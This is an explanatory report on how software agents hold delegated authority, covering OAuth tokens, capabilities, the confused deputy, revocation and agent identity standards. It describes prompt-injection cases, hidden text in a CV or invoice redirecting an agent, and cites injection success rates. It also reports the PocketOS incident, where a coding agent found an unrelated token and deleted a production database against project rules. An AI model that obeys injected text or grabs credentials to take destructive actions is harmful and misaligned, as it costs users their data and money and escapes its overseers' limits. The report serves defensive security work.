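# How software agents carry a person's authority: credentials, permissions and revocation

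## Authority, permissions and credentials

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a person or an organisation. Today it usually runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and acts by calling other systems, such as those of a bank, a mail provider or a code repository. Those systems have no access to what the person behind the agent wants. They receive only a request with an attached credential, a piece of data showing that somebody previously allowed requests of this kind. Access control is the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which resource. Much of its vocabulary was in place by 1975.

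Suppose Ana lets her AI assistant pay one supplier's invoices, at most £500 each, until Friday. This arrangement has four parties. Ana is the principal, the person the agent acts for and gets its authority from. The assistant is the agent. The issuer is the system that creates credentials and can declare them invalid, here the part of her bank's software that handles logins and consent. The service is the system that receives requests and carries them out or refuses them, here the bank's payment system. Ana tells the issuer what the assistant may do, and the issuer gives the assistant a credential, which the assistant attaches to every payment request. The service checks the credential and either pays or refuses. (OAuth, a widely used standard for this exchange, calls the issuer an "authorization server" and the service a "resource server".) One company may run both the issuer and the service,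 as Ana's bank does, but they are separate pieces of software, and the service may well check a credential without contacting the issuer.

### What Ana gives and what the assistant holds

Authority is everything the assistant is entitled to do on Ana's behalf. A permission is a single rule within that authority, allowing a stated operation on a stated resource, such as paying a particular supplier from a particular account. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction and warn that permission for one step does not cover the next. For example, an assistant that may open a document may not necessarily send it to anyone.

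A grant is Ana's act of giving authority, with its conditions (the £500 ceiling, the Friday deadline), and also the record of that act. An approval is her explicit yes to one action or one class of actions. If the supplier sends a bill for £620 and the assistant asks whether to pay it anyway, her answer is an approval. A credential is the data the assistant presents to show that it holds the grant. Ana's decision therefore exists in her head, in the issuer's records and as a string of characters on the machine that runs the assistant, and these versions can differ. They differ slightly from the start, because Ana presumably wants to pay only for goods that have arrived, and the grant's conditions (this supplier, £500, Friday) don't include that requirement.

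"Principal" has a broader meaning in the older literature. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder use it for any entity that can receive an authorisation, which they call "the unit of accountability in a computer system". The assistant is also a principal in this sense, and Zhou and Zhang count it as one. For delegation, it is clearer to keep the word for the person or organisation the authority comes from.

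Authentication, for example by password, establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines what that party may do. A bank can be certain that it is dealing with Ana's assistant and still have to refuse a payment of £600. A credential can also authorise a request without authenticating anyone. Anyone with a copy of an API key (a fixed secret string that a program sends with its requests) or a bearer token (a credential that works for whoever holds it) can make the request. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out in *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, that these credentials do not prove identity.

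According to the same post, people commonly give the agent their own password instead of issuing it a separate credential. The bank then authenticates "Ana" and authorises everything Ana may do, and its logs no longer separate her payments from the assistant's. If she later disputes one, neither she nor the bank can easily show who made it.

Ana's narrower grant follows a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder named least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. A thief who copied the assistant's credential could only pay Ana's own supplier, in amounts up to £500, until Friday, whereas with her password he could empty the account. But "at most £500 each" doesn't limit the total, so twenty invoices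 at £500 would come to £10,000.

### Lists and capabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with a guard at its only door. The guard admits a visitor only if something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. A system can keep most of the information needed for this check with either the guard or the visitor.

A service can use an access control list or a capability to decide whether to allow a request. An access control list records who may use each resource and how. When a request arrives, the service authenticates the requester and looks up the name. A capability, as Saltzer and Schroeder use the term, is an unforgeable ticket that the service accepts as proof that the presenter may have access to the object named on it. The service then needs no list and need not know who the requester is. In Ana's case, the bank might keep an entry reading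 "Ana's assistant: this supplier, £500, Friday", or the assistant might carry a token that represents that right.

On paper the two look like the same information sorted differently. Butler Lampson's access matrix of 1971 has a row for each party and a column for each resource:

| | Payments to the supplier | Invoice folder | Account settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | pay | read, delete | change |
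| Assistant | pay up to £500, until Friday | read | nothing |
| Accountant | nothing | read | nothing |

In a table of permissions with a row for each holder and a column for each resource, a column stored with its resource is an access list, and a row stored with its holder is a set of capabilities. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), argue that the table makes the two look more alike than they are, because it shows permissions at one moment and omits how systems use and change them. Somebody has to keep the names on an access list current, so in practice the list names user accounts rather than individual running programs. If Ana runs three assistants under one account, an access list treats them as one party, while a capability system lets each assistant hold its own set of capabilities.

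Lists and capabilities also differ in how a request identifies its target. With a list, the requester names the resource, for example by file name or account number, and the system then checks whether the requester has the right to use it. A capability both identifies the resource and carries the right to use it.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk made the difference precise in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They defined a small programming language and gave it two sets of rules, one modelled on access control and the other on capabilities. Under the access rules, a program can obtain a reference to an object it has no right to change, and the system stops it only when it tries to write to that object, whereas under the capability rules it can never obtain the reference. They proved that the access rules permit every step the capability rules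 permit, as well as some that the capability rules forbid.

Miller and colleagues argue that in most operating systems built on capabilities, the system keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data, so a program can pass one on only to a program it already has a channel to. The common comparison of a capability to a key misses this restriction, because anyone can copy a key and hand it on. The comparison does fit a secret string sent over the internet, which has no such protection.

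Miller and colleagues also define ambient authority, which is authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to doors that have no keys and open automatically for people who are allowed through. Files on an ordinary Unix computer work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. The program never indicates which of its rights it means to use. Many agents now run with ambient authority. Fisher and Galluzzo describe the common practice of installing an agent on a user's own machine, under the user's own account, where it can impersonate the user and act with the user's full access. If Ana's assistant works through a browser in which she has already logged in to her bank, it makes every click with all the permissions she has there.

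### The confused deputy

The standard example of the trouble this causes comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy told it in a short 1988 note, *The Confused Deputy*, as a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The engineers had the compiler write statistics on which language features customers used to a file in that directory, STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. A customer running the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer learned the name of another file in SYSX, BILL, which held the company's billing information, and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating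 system, which opened the file because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check had worked as designed. The customer had no right to write to BILL but never tried to do so directly, and the compiler that wrote to it did have the right. The compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse names in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse names in SYSX, because some people may legitimately write to that directory, and because the directory didn't yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing BILL alone leaves every other sensitive file exposed.

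Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It has some authority from the customer who runs it and some from its licence, and it could not specify which to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

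Using a separate capability for each file solves the problem. The engineers give the compiler a capability for STAT and for no other file in SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to BILL has no capability for it to pass. The compiler does not inspect names or guess at anyone's rights; it writes statistics with the engineers' capability and debugging output with the customer's. It must still keep track of which capability is for which purpose. Miller and colleagues note that a program that tries each of its capabilities until one works is vulnerable to the same confusion as before.

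Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker explicitly names the deputy's target, as Tymshare's customer did, but Rajani and colleagues proved that they do not stop every attack in which the attacker influences the choice of target implicitly. For example, a caller might give the compiler only a number, with no reference to a file. If the compiler uses that number to choose among its own files, the caller still influences which file it uses. Rajani and colleagues also found restrictions on programs under which capabilities would prevent every such attack, but a language with those restrictions would have almost no practical use.

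### When the deputy is a language model

Hardy's compiler followed the same steps on every run, but a language-model agent works out its steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang observe that different routes to one goal can touch different resources and have different outside effects. That makes least privilege harder to apply, since nobody knows in advance exactly what the job will need. Text that the agent reads along the way can also redirect it, which is called prompt injection. It happens when a developer combines their own instructions with somebody else's text in one input, and the model acts on instructions hidden in that text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its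 instructions and approve the CV for interview. Databases once had a similar flaw, which engineers fixed by making the software keep commands and data apart. A language model can't enforce that separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from its whole input. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will fully fix the problem.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a case similar to Tymshare's accident. An employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, for administrative work. If the agent uses its own access to answer, it repeats the compiler's mistake. In prompt injection, the attacker need not be a user of the system. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes that case this way: "The agent is authorized; the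 use is not intended." Suppose Ana's assistant receives an invoice with a hidden sentence giving new bank details for the supplier. If her grant limits payments to the supplier's existing account, the service refuses the payment. If it allows any payment up to £500, the service accepts the valid credential and sends the money to the attacker.

How often this works depends heavily on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5% against the least resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attack on its Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios,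 though in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 tries still succeeded 2.0% of the time. Models still differ widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives success rates per attempt from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models in a November 2026 contest, one of a series that draws on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its own rules) as well as injections. Even a low rate is a risk when an attacker can keep sending invoices. At 0.5% a try, a hundred independent tries would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. David C advises putting the limits in ordinary software outside the model, where persuasive text has no effect. A credential that the service checks is one such limit.

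### A copy of a past decision

Such a limit is only as good as the decision behind it, and that decision can change. Saltzer and Schroeder asked that a system check every access to every object, and they were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If somebody's authority changes, the system has to update every remembered result, including credentials, which are held outside the system that issued them.

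Suppose Ana sets up the grant on Monday. On Wednesday the supplier delivers a batch of broken parts, and she decides to pay nothing more until they replace it. Her decision doesn't change the credential. When the next invoice arrives, for £480, the assistant presents the credential, the service confirms that the supplier is correct, the amount is under the ceiling and the date is before Friday, and the payment goes out. To prevent this, Ana would have had to tell the bank or the assistant that she was withdrawing the grant, which is called revocation, and the withdrawal would have had to reach the payment system before the invoice did.

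## Bearer tokens and what happens when they are copied

Ana's bank would probably issue the assistant's credential through OAuth 2, the version of the OAuth standard now in general use. OAuth lets Ana authorise the assistant without giving it her password. The assistant then receives one or two tokens, usually bearer tokens.

### From consent to the first payment

The exchange goes through Ana's browser:

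1. The assistant opens the bank's login page. The link names the assistant, the scope it wants (a label for what it may do) and the service it means to call. The link also contains a hash, a scrambled form that nobody can practically reverse, of a random secret the assistant has just generated.
2. Ana logs in and reads a consent screen: this assistant wants to pay this supplier, up to £500 an invoice, until Friday. She agrees. The assistant never sees her password.
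3. The issuer sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorisation code, a string that works once and expires within minutes.
4. The assistant sends the code straight to the issuer, along with the random secret. The issuer hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash in the original link. If they match, it returns an access token and often a refresh token.
5. The assistant attaches the access token to a payment request, in a header line that begins "Authorization: Bearer". The payment system checks the token and pays the invoice.
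6. When the access token expires, perhaps after an hour, the assistant sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token. Ana doesn't have to do anything.

Because of the refresh token, the assistant could still have a valid credential on Wednesday, after the broken parts arrived. The issuer was renewing access based on Monday's consent.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, follows much the same sequence for tools on the web. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the agent first calls the tool's server without a token. The server rejects the call with a reply that points to a document naming the issuer. The reply should also list the scope the request needs. The browser opens for the user to decide only after this reply.

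Consent screens vary in how much they let the user decide. The one at Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases, is fairly fine-grained. According to Railway's *Scopes and User Consent*, the user picks which projects to share, and the outside app can access only those. An app that asks for administrator rights on behalf of an ordinary member gets only a member's rights.

The random secret protects the code as it passes through the browser, where other software might read it, because a thief who has only the code can't exchange it. This technique is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and MCP requires it. An ordinary access token has no such protection, and a refresh token may be even more useful to a thief, who can use it to get one access token after another. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires issuers to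 replace the refresh token at every use when the client is a program that can't reliably keep a secret, such as an app on a user's laptop. If a thief and the assistant both hold the same refresh token, whichever uses it second presents a token the issuer has already retired, which alerts the issuer to the copy.

### What a token contains

Many issuers write the access token as a JSON Web Token, which has a header, a set of fields and a signature. Decoded, the fields of the assistant's token might look like this:

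| Field | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| iss | login.bank.example | the issuer |
| sub | customer-4417 | Ana's account |
| client_id | invoice-assistant | the program that received the token |
| aud | payments.bank.example | the audience: the service meant to accept it |
| scope | pay:supplier-88 | what it allows |
| iat | Monday 09:00 | time of issue |
| exp | Monday 10:00 | time of expiry |
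| jti | 7f3a-19c2 | a serial number |

(Real tokens give times as a count of seconds since 1970.) None of these fields contains the £500 ceiling. The bank could add a field for it, or store it in its own records under that scope.

Anyone can decode a token of this kind without a key. The sample token in MCP's specification begins with the characters eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiIs, which decode to text naming the signing method, HS256. The signature makes changes to the fields detectable but does not hide them. If a thief changed supplier-88 to supplier-89, the signature would no longer match.

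The payment system can check a self-contained token like this one without contacting the issuer. It typically downloads the issuer's public key in advance and uses that key to check the signature. *Securing an MCP Server on ASP.NET Core* (Kovalenko, 2026) presents an example server for expense claims that checks the token's signature, issuer, lifetime and audience before it considers the caller's request.

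An opaque token is a random string with no fields inside. The payment system sends it to the issuer, which looks up its own record and reports whether the token is still valid and what it allows. Each lookup requires an extra message, and payments may stop if the issuer is down. But a cancelled opaque token fails at the next lookup, while a cancelled self-contained token can keep passing the signature check until it expires.

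Both formats are normally bearer tokens, which the IETF's internet standard *RFC 6750* defines as tokens that anyone who holds them can use. A successful check therefore shows only that the issuer created the token, that it covers this request and that it hasn't expired. The client_id field records which program the token was issued to, and it doesn't change if the token is stolen. Some tokens don't correspond to a person. Railway's *Access Groups* explains that a token for a workspace (a team's shared account) authenticates as the workspace, and advises customers to share one only with people they would make administrators.

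### Where copies collect

A token has to exist in at least one place outside the issuer, and agent systems tend to add more. Command-line tools and scripts often keep tokens in files. MCP's rules for the web don't apply to tool servers that run on the user's own machine and talk to the agent directly. Those servers should take their credentials "from the environment", which in practice often means environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Tokens can also end up in logs. Kovalenko describes an expense server whose logs contain the whole authorisation header, including the token.

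An agent can also copy a token into its context, the text the model works from. Suppose Ana's assistant opens a settings file to find out why a payment failed, and the file contains a token. The token is now in the context, and the software around the model may send it to the model's provider again at each later step, save it in a transcript or pass it to another agent, though nobody decided to copy it. Someone who hides instructions in a web page or an invoice can then get the agent to send the token elsewhere. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes demonstrations of such theft. The security firm Invariant Labs used malicious tools to extract SSH keys (which open remote machines) and configuration files from two popular agent programs, Claude Desktop and Cursor.

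Many organisations also share credentials on purpose. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identity. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group report private equity firms whose assistants log in to email with a partner's credentials. They have also seen four-month tokens stored in vaults (encrypted stores for secrets) for agents to use. The group recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations, since a copied four-month token may stay usable for most of those four months.

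At 07:28 UTC on 20 October 2026, an attacker broke partly out of the isolation around a customer's build (the process that turns source code into a running program) at Railway and stole a credential that Railway's build servers used (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway revoked the credential at 17:28. The credential therefore worked for ten hours after the theft, including three and a half hours after the alert.

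The attacker used it to read stored records of other customers' builds, which Railway's scheduling software kept to run each job. These records included the secrets that customers had passed to the build. The attacker also obtained Railway's source code, which helped in a second round of attacks. In all, the attacker took and decrypted customers' stored variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000. Cooper and colleagues believe the aim was to find keys for AI providers and resell them.

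On the evening of 21 October, Railway invalidated every user session and token it had issued, but passwords and keys issued by other companies had to be cancelled at those companies. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warned customers of the database company Prisma that creating a new connection string, which contains the database password, doesn't disable the old one. A customer could switch every program to the new password without realising that the thief's copy of the old one still worked. Prisma's credentials also can't be read-only or limited to certain tables, so that copy gave full access to the database.

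### The PocketOS deletion

The best-known agent incident of this kind involved no theft. PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, kept its database on Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted that database. PocketOS's founder, Crane (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway's Abdelwahab (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) agree on most of what happened.

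The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, and found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. The agent sent a single request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it commands) accepted the request and deleted the production volume, which held the live data. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

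PocketOS's backups disappeared with the volume, and the most recent one Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies that narrower types existed but the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. Railway's *Public API* supports Abdelwahab on resources. It lists tokens for an account, for one workspace, and for one environment of one project, as well as the tokens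 that outside apps obtain through OAuth. A token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But Crane seems largely right about operations. The three kinds of token that a customer can create directly differ in which resources they reach, and *Public API* lists no option for domain changes alone. A token for managing domains in the production environment might well have been able to delete its volumes too.

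The token's broad permissions and long life both contributed to what happened. Crane stored it without knowing what it could do, and writes that he would never have kept it if he had known.

The mistake was permanent because Railway's API deleted volumes immediately. Someone who deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway's website for human users, had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's staff knew about this difference. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the same API command and asked for the data back (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard". That customer reported the deletion as their own mistake, so the missing delay was dangerous even without an agent.

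The agent searched for a credential it hadn't been given for the task and used it to delete a volume without being asked. Crane's project rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. When asked to explain afterwards, the agent admitted it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of why it acted is weak evidence of the actual cause, but the request itself is on record. Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice, and that the token system and the API have to enforce the limits. That fits the incident, because a service that blocked domain tokens from deleting volumes would have stopped this request whatever the agent had inferred.

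Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to every deletion made through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. It also promised to make each token's scope clearer. Its documentation still lists the account token, which can do anything its owner can.

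### Restricting where a token works

A common defence against copied tokens is to limit each one to a single service. When the assistant requests a token, it names the service it intends to call. The issuer writes that name into the token's audience field, and every service rejects tokens that carry another service's name. A token that leaks from Ana's photo storage is then useless at her bank. Kovalenko warns that without this check, a token issued for a file service may also work on an expense server.

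Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool server must accept only tokens issued for itself and must not pass them on to another service. To call another service, it must obtain a separate token from that service's issuer. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. An attacker who breaks into one service could use forwarded tokens at all the others that accept them, and the last service's logs may attribute a request to the wrong party. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through a tool server that forwards tokens without checking them.

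Forwarding is tempting because it takes so little code. Bluchet (2026), in *Authenticating an MCP Server to an External API*, describes building an app for managing a garage and then moving its search for car parts into a second app. The quickest way to connect them was to copy the user's token from the incoming request to the outgoing one. It worked, and the parts app even knew who the user was, but the token's audience was the garage app. Bluchet replaced this with a token that belongs to the garage app itself, plus a separate header naming the user. The parts app now has to trust the garage app to name the right person. (Token exchange, in which an issuer swaps one token for another that can record both parties, is another way to connect them.)

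Many servers may not enforce the rule. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that many developers still omit the audience check and the request field that names the intended service, which MCP has required since June 2025. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, cautions that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. Authorisation itself is still optional in MCP.

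An audience check would probably have helped in the October theft. The stolen build credential was meant only for finishing builds, such as storing their results, yet the scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client. The same check would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent sent the domain token to Railway's API, which the token was meant for. Nor would it stop a thief who copies the assistant's payment token and uses it at the bank's payment system, since that is the token's intended recipient.

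### Tying a token to a key

An issuer can tie a token to a cryptographic key so that a copied token is useless without the key, even at the right service. *OAuth 2.0 Proof-of-Possession (PoP) Security Architecture* (Hunt, Richer and colleagues, 2015), an early draft on the subject, starts from the weakness that anyone holding a bearer token can use it without proving they have a key.

OAuth now has two main ways to require that. In DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the assistant generates a private and a public key, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the assistant sends a short statement signed with the private key, containing the web address it is calling, the type of request, the time, a one-time serial number and a hash of the token. The payment system checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint. Under mutual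 TLS, the token contains a fingerprint of the assistant's certificate, and setting up the encrypted connection requires the assistant to prove that it holds the matching private key.

A thief who finds a key-bound token in a log can't use it, because the log doesn't contain the private key, but one who copies a whole directory may get both the token and the key. The OpenID Foundation recommends keeping agents' credentials in protected hardware, such as the security chip in many laptops, which can sign with a key without releasing it. Software on the same machine may still be able to get signatures from the chip.

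The protection also doesn't stop the agent itself from misusing its token. If a hidden sentence in an invoice redirects Ana's assistant, the assistant signs the fraudulent payment with its own key, and every check passes. In the PocketOS case, the token in the file would have been useless to the agent if the key had been on another machine. But if Railway's command-line tool had kept the key on the same machine, the agent could perhaps have run that tool to sign its request. A standard DPoP signature also doesn't cover the body of the request. Railway's API receives all its commands at one address and reads the operation from the body, so the signed statements for a domain change and a volume deletion would differ only in their time and serial number.

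### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A credential broker is a separate program that keeps the token and gives the agent only a handle, such as "supplier-payments". To pay an invoice, the assistant sends the broker the handle and the payment details. The broker checks the request against its rules, attaches the token, forwards the request to the bank and returns the bank's response. The token never enters the model's context, so no text in an invoice can make the assistant reveal it.

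Some organisations already run something similar out of necessity. The OpenID Foundation notes that in March 2026, direct access to most language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys, and that some companies deployed gateways solely to keep those keys away from agents. It recommends that a gateway also verify which agent is calling and which tool it is requesting, then issue a token limited to that one operation.

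If the broker accepts a handle from any caller, the handle is a bearer token for anyone who can reach the broker. MCP has a rule for a related case, the handles that tool servers give out for things like shopping carts. A server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and should record which user each handle belongs to so that it can reject the handle when somebody else presents it.

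A broker's rules about which requests may use a token matter as much as hiding the token from the agent. If a broker had attached PocketOS's token to any request the agent sent, the agent would have deleted the volume just as quickly without ever seeing the token. Brokers also keep many secrets in one place, which makes them attractive to attackers, as Railway's store of customer variables was in October.

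Railway now points agents to its own MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on the user's disk. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that can be true only for requests that go through the server. PocketOS's agent searched files for a token, and an old account token in one of those files would still let an agent call the API directly.

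## Showing who delegated what to whom

Hiding a token or tying it to a key makes theft harder, but it doesn't show whether Ana or her assistant made a particular payment. If the assistant logs in as Ana, the bank's log reads "customer-4417 paid supplier-88 £480". If it uses a credential that records the delegation, the log can read "invoice-assistant, for customer-4417, paid supplier-88 £480". This record matters even more when the assistant passes parts of the job to other agents.

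### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, calls the first arrangement impersonation. The agent has all of Ana's rights within some context, and the service can't distinguish it from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for Ana.

An issuer can limit impersonation by giving the assistant a token that names only Ana but covers one supplier and works once. The bank is then fairly safe from overspending, but it still can't tell whether Ana or the assistant made the payment, and it can't block the assistant without blocking Ana too. NIST warned in an August 2026 post that this matters most for financial transactions and health records, where organisations need to prove afterwards who did what. It recommended that every agent have its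 own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system operating it.

### Exchanging one token for another

RFC 8693 lets a program trade a token it already has for a new one. To get a token that records a delegation, the assistant sends the issuer two tokens. The "subject token" represents Ana, and the "actor token" represents the assistant. The request can also name the service the assistant wants to call and the scope it needs. The issuer validates both tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token with fields like these:

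```
{
  "iss": "login.bank.example",
  "aud": "payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "customer-4417",
  "scope": "pay:supplier-88",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
}
```

The "sub" field (subject) identifies the person whose authority is being used, and "act" (actor) identifies the party using it. If the assistant sends only the subject token, the result can't be delegation, and the new token has Ana in "sub" and no "act" field. Ana's original token can contain a "may_act" field, which names a party that may act for her, and the issuer can check that field before agreeing to the exchange.

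Now suppose the assistant hands the invoice to a specialised payment agent. The assistant calls that agent with a token issued for the purpose, and the payment agent exchanges it for one that the bank's payment system will accept. The new token has one "act" field inside another:

```
"sub": "customer-4417",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the earliest is the most deeply nested. The bank can see that Ana authorised the assistant, which called the payment agent, which sent the request.

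But Jones and colleagues require the bank to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it makes its decision. The earlier actors are "informational only". If the bank trusts the payment agent but distrusts the assistant, it can't refuse the token on that ground under the standard. The issuer would have to refuse the exchange instead. The nested fields are therefore useful mainly for audits, and they are only as reliable as the issuer that wrote them. If the issuer doesn't check who is requesting an exchange, a thief can also trade one stolen token for others.

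The token that Ana's assistant got through the consent screen already named both parties in a simpler way, with her account in "sub" and the assistant in "client_id". Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) recommend this arrangement in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. It works well for one agent, but "client_id" identifies only one program, so it can't also record the agents before it. McGuinness (2026), in another IETF draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent actors across the different kinds of token. Two services can both follow the standards and still look for the agent's name in different places.

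### The logic of "speaks for"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, 1992) presents a logic for chains of delegation. Its central relation is "speaks for", written A ⇒ B. If A speaks for B, a service may treat any statement by A as though B had made it. Under the delegation rule, if B says that A speaks for B, the service may believe it, because B is entitled to delegate its own authority.

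The "speaks for" relation also passes along a chain. If a key speaks for the payment agent, the payment agent speaks for the assistant, and the assistant speaks for Ana, then the key speaks for Ana. A bank that receives a payment request signed with that key can conclude "Ana says: pay". This proves that the request has Ana's authority, but it is impersonation because the conclusion mentions only Ana.

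Lampson and his co-authors therefore also allowed compound principals such as "assistant for Ana". A bank can put this compound principal on an access list with fewer rights than Ana has alone. The "sub" and "act" fields together express much the same idea.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, start their list of six delegation types from the unrestricted "speaks for" relation. The other five types restrict it, and a single grant can combine several of them:

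| Type | What it would mean for Ana |
|---|---|
| Full | The assistant may do anything she may do |
| Scoped | It may pay only this supplier, at most £500 each time |
| Conditional | It may pay only while it runs on her office network |
| Depth-bounded | It may pass the job to one more agent, which may not pass it on |
| Temporal | It may pay until Friday |
| Group | It may pay only if Ana and her business partner both agree |

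A depth limit is the hardest of these to enforce with bearer tokens. Ana's token might forbid further delegation, but the assistant could still give another agent a copy, and the bank would see nothing unusual.

### Agent identity standards at the end of 2026

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using. They propose a signed credential that contains the agent's identity, properties and permissions, the contexts in which those permissions apply, and information about the user. They build it on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard that extends OAuth.

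It is more unusual for a credential to record the agent's properties. South and colleagues describe an agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's basic credentials. The portal gives it the complete patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a routine caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the credential had recorded that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have requested a human review. A signature on such a statement shows who made it, but somebody still has to check that it is true.

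South was also lead editor of *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation. The paper finds that OAuth already works well for agents inside one organisation, or for a consumer connecting an agent to an account. It may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries, work long after the user has left, or serve several people at once. An assistant in a group chat, for example, may work for people with different permissions, which no popular protocol supports. Agents that operate a web browser directly pose a harder problem, because they bypass the interfaces where OAuth does its checks.

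There is broad agreement that agents need their own identities. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a NIST request for information and lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among the organisations in favour. It also reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. In its own response, the OpenID Foundation describes the identity infrastructure beneath agents as "still maturing" and warns that people expect finer control than organisations have put in place.

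NIST was still gathering views in 2026. In February its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking how agents differ from other software and how standards might need to change. The August post recommends combining two existing standards, OAuth and SPIFFE, the second of which gives each running program its own name and short-lived credentials. It says consumer services are harder, because a bank can't easily tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

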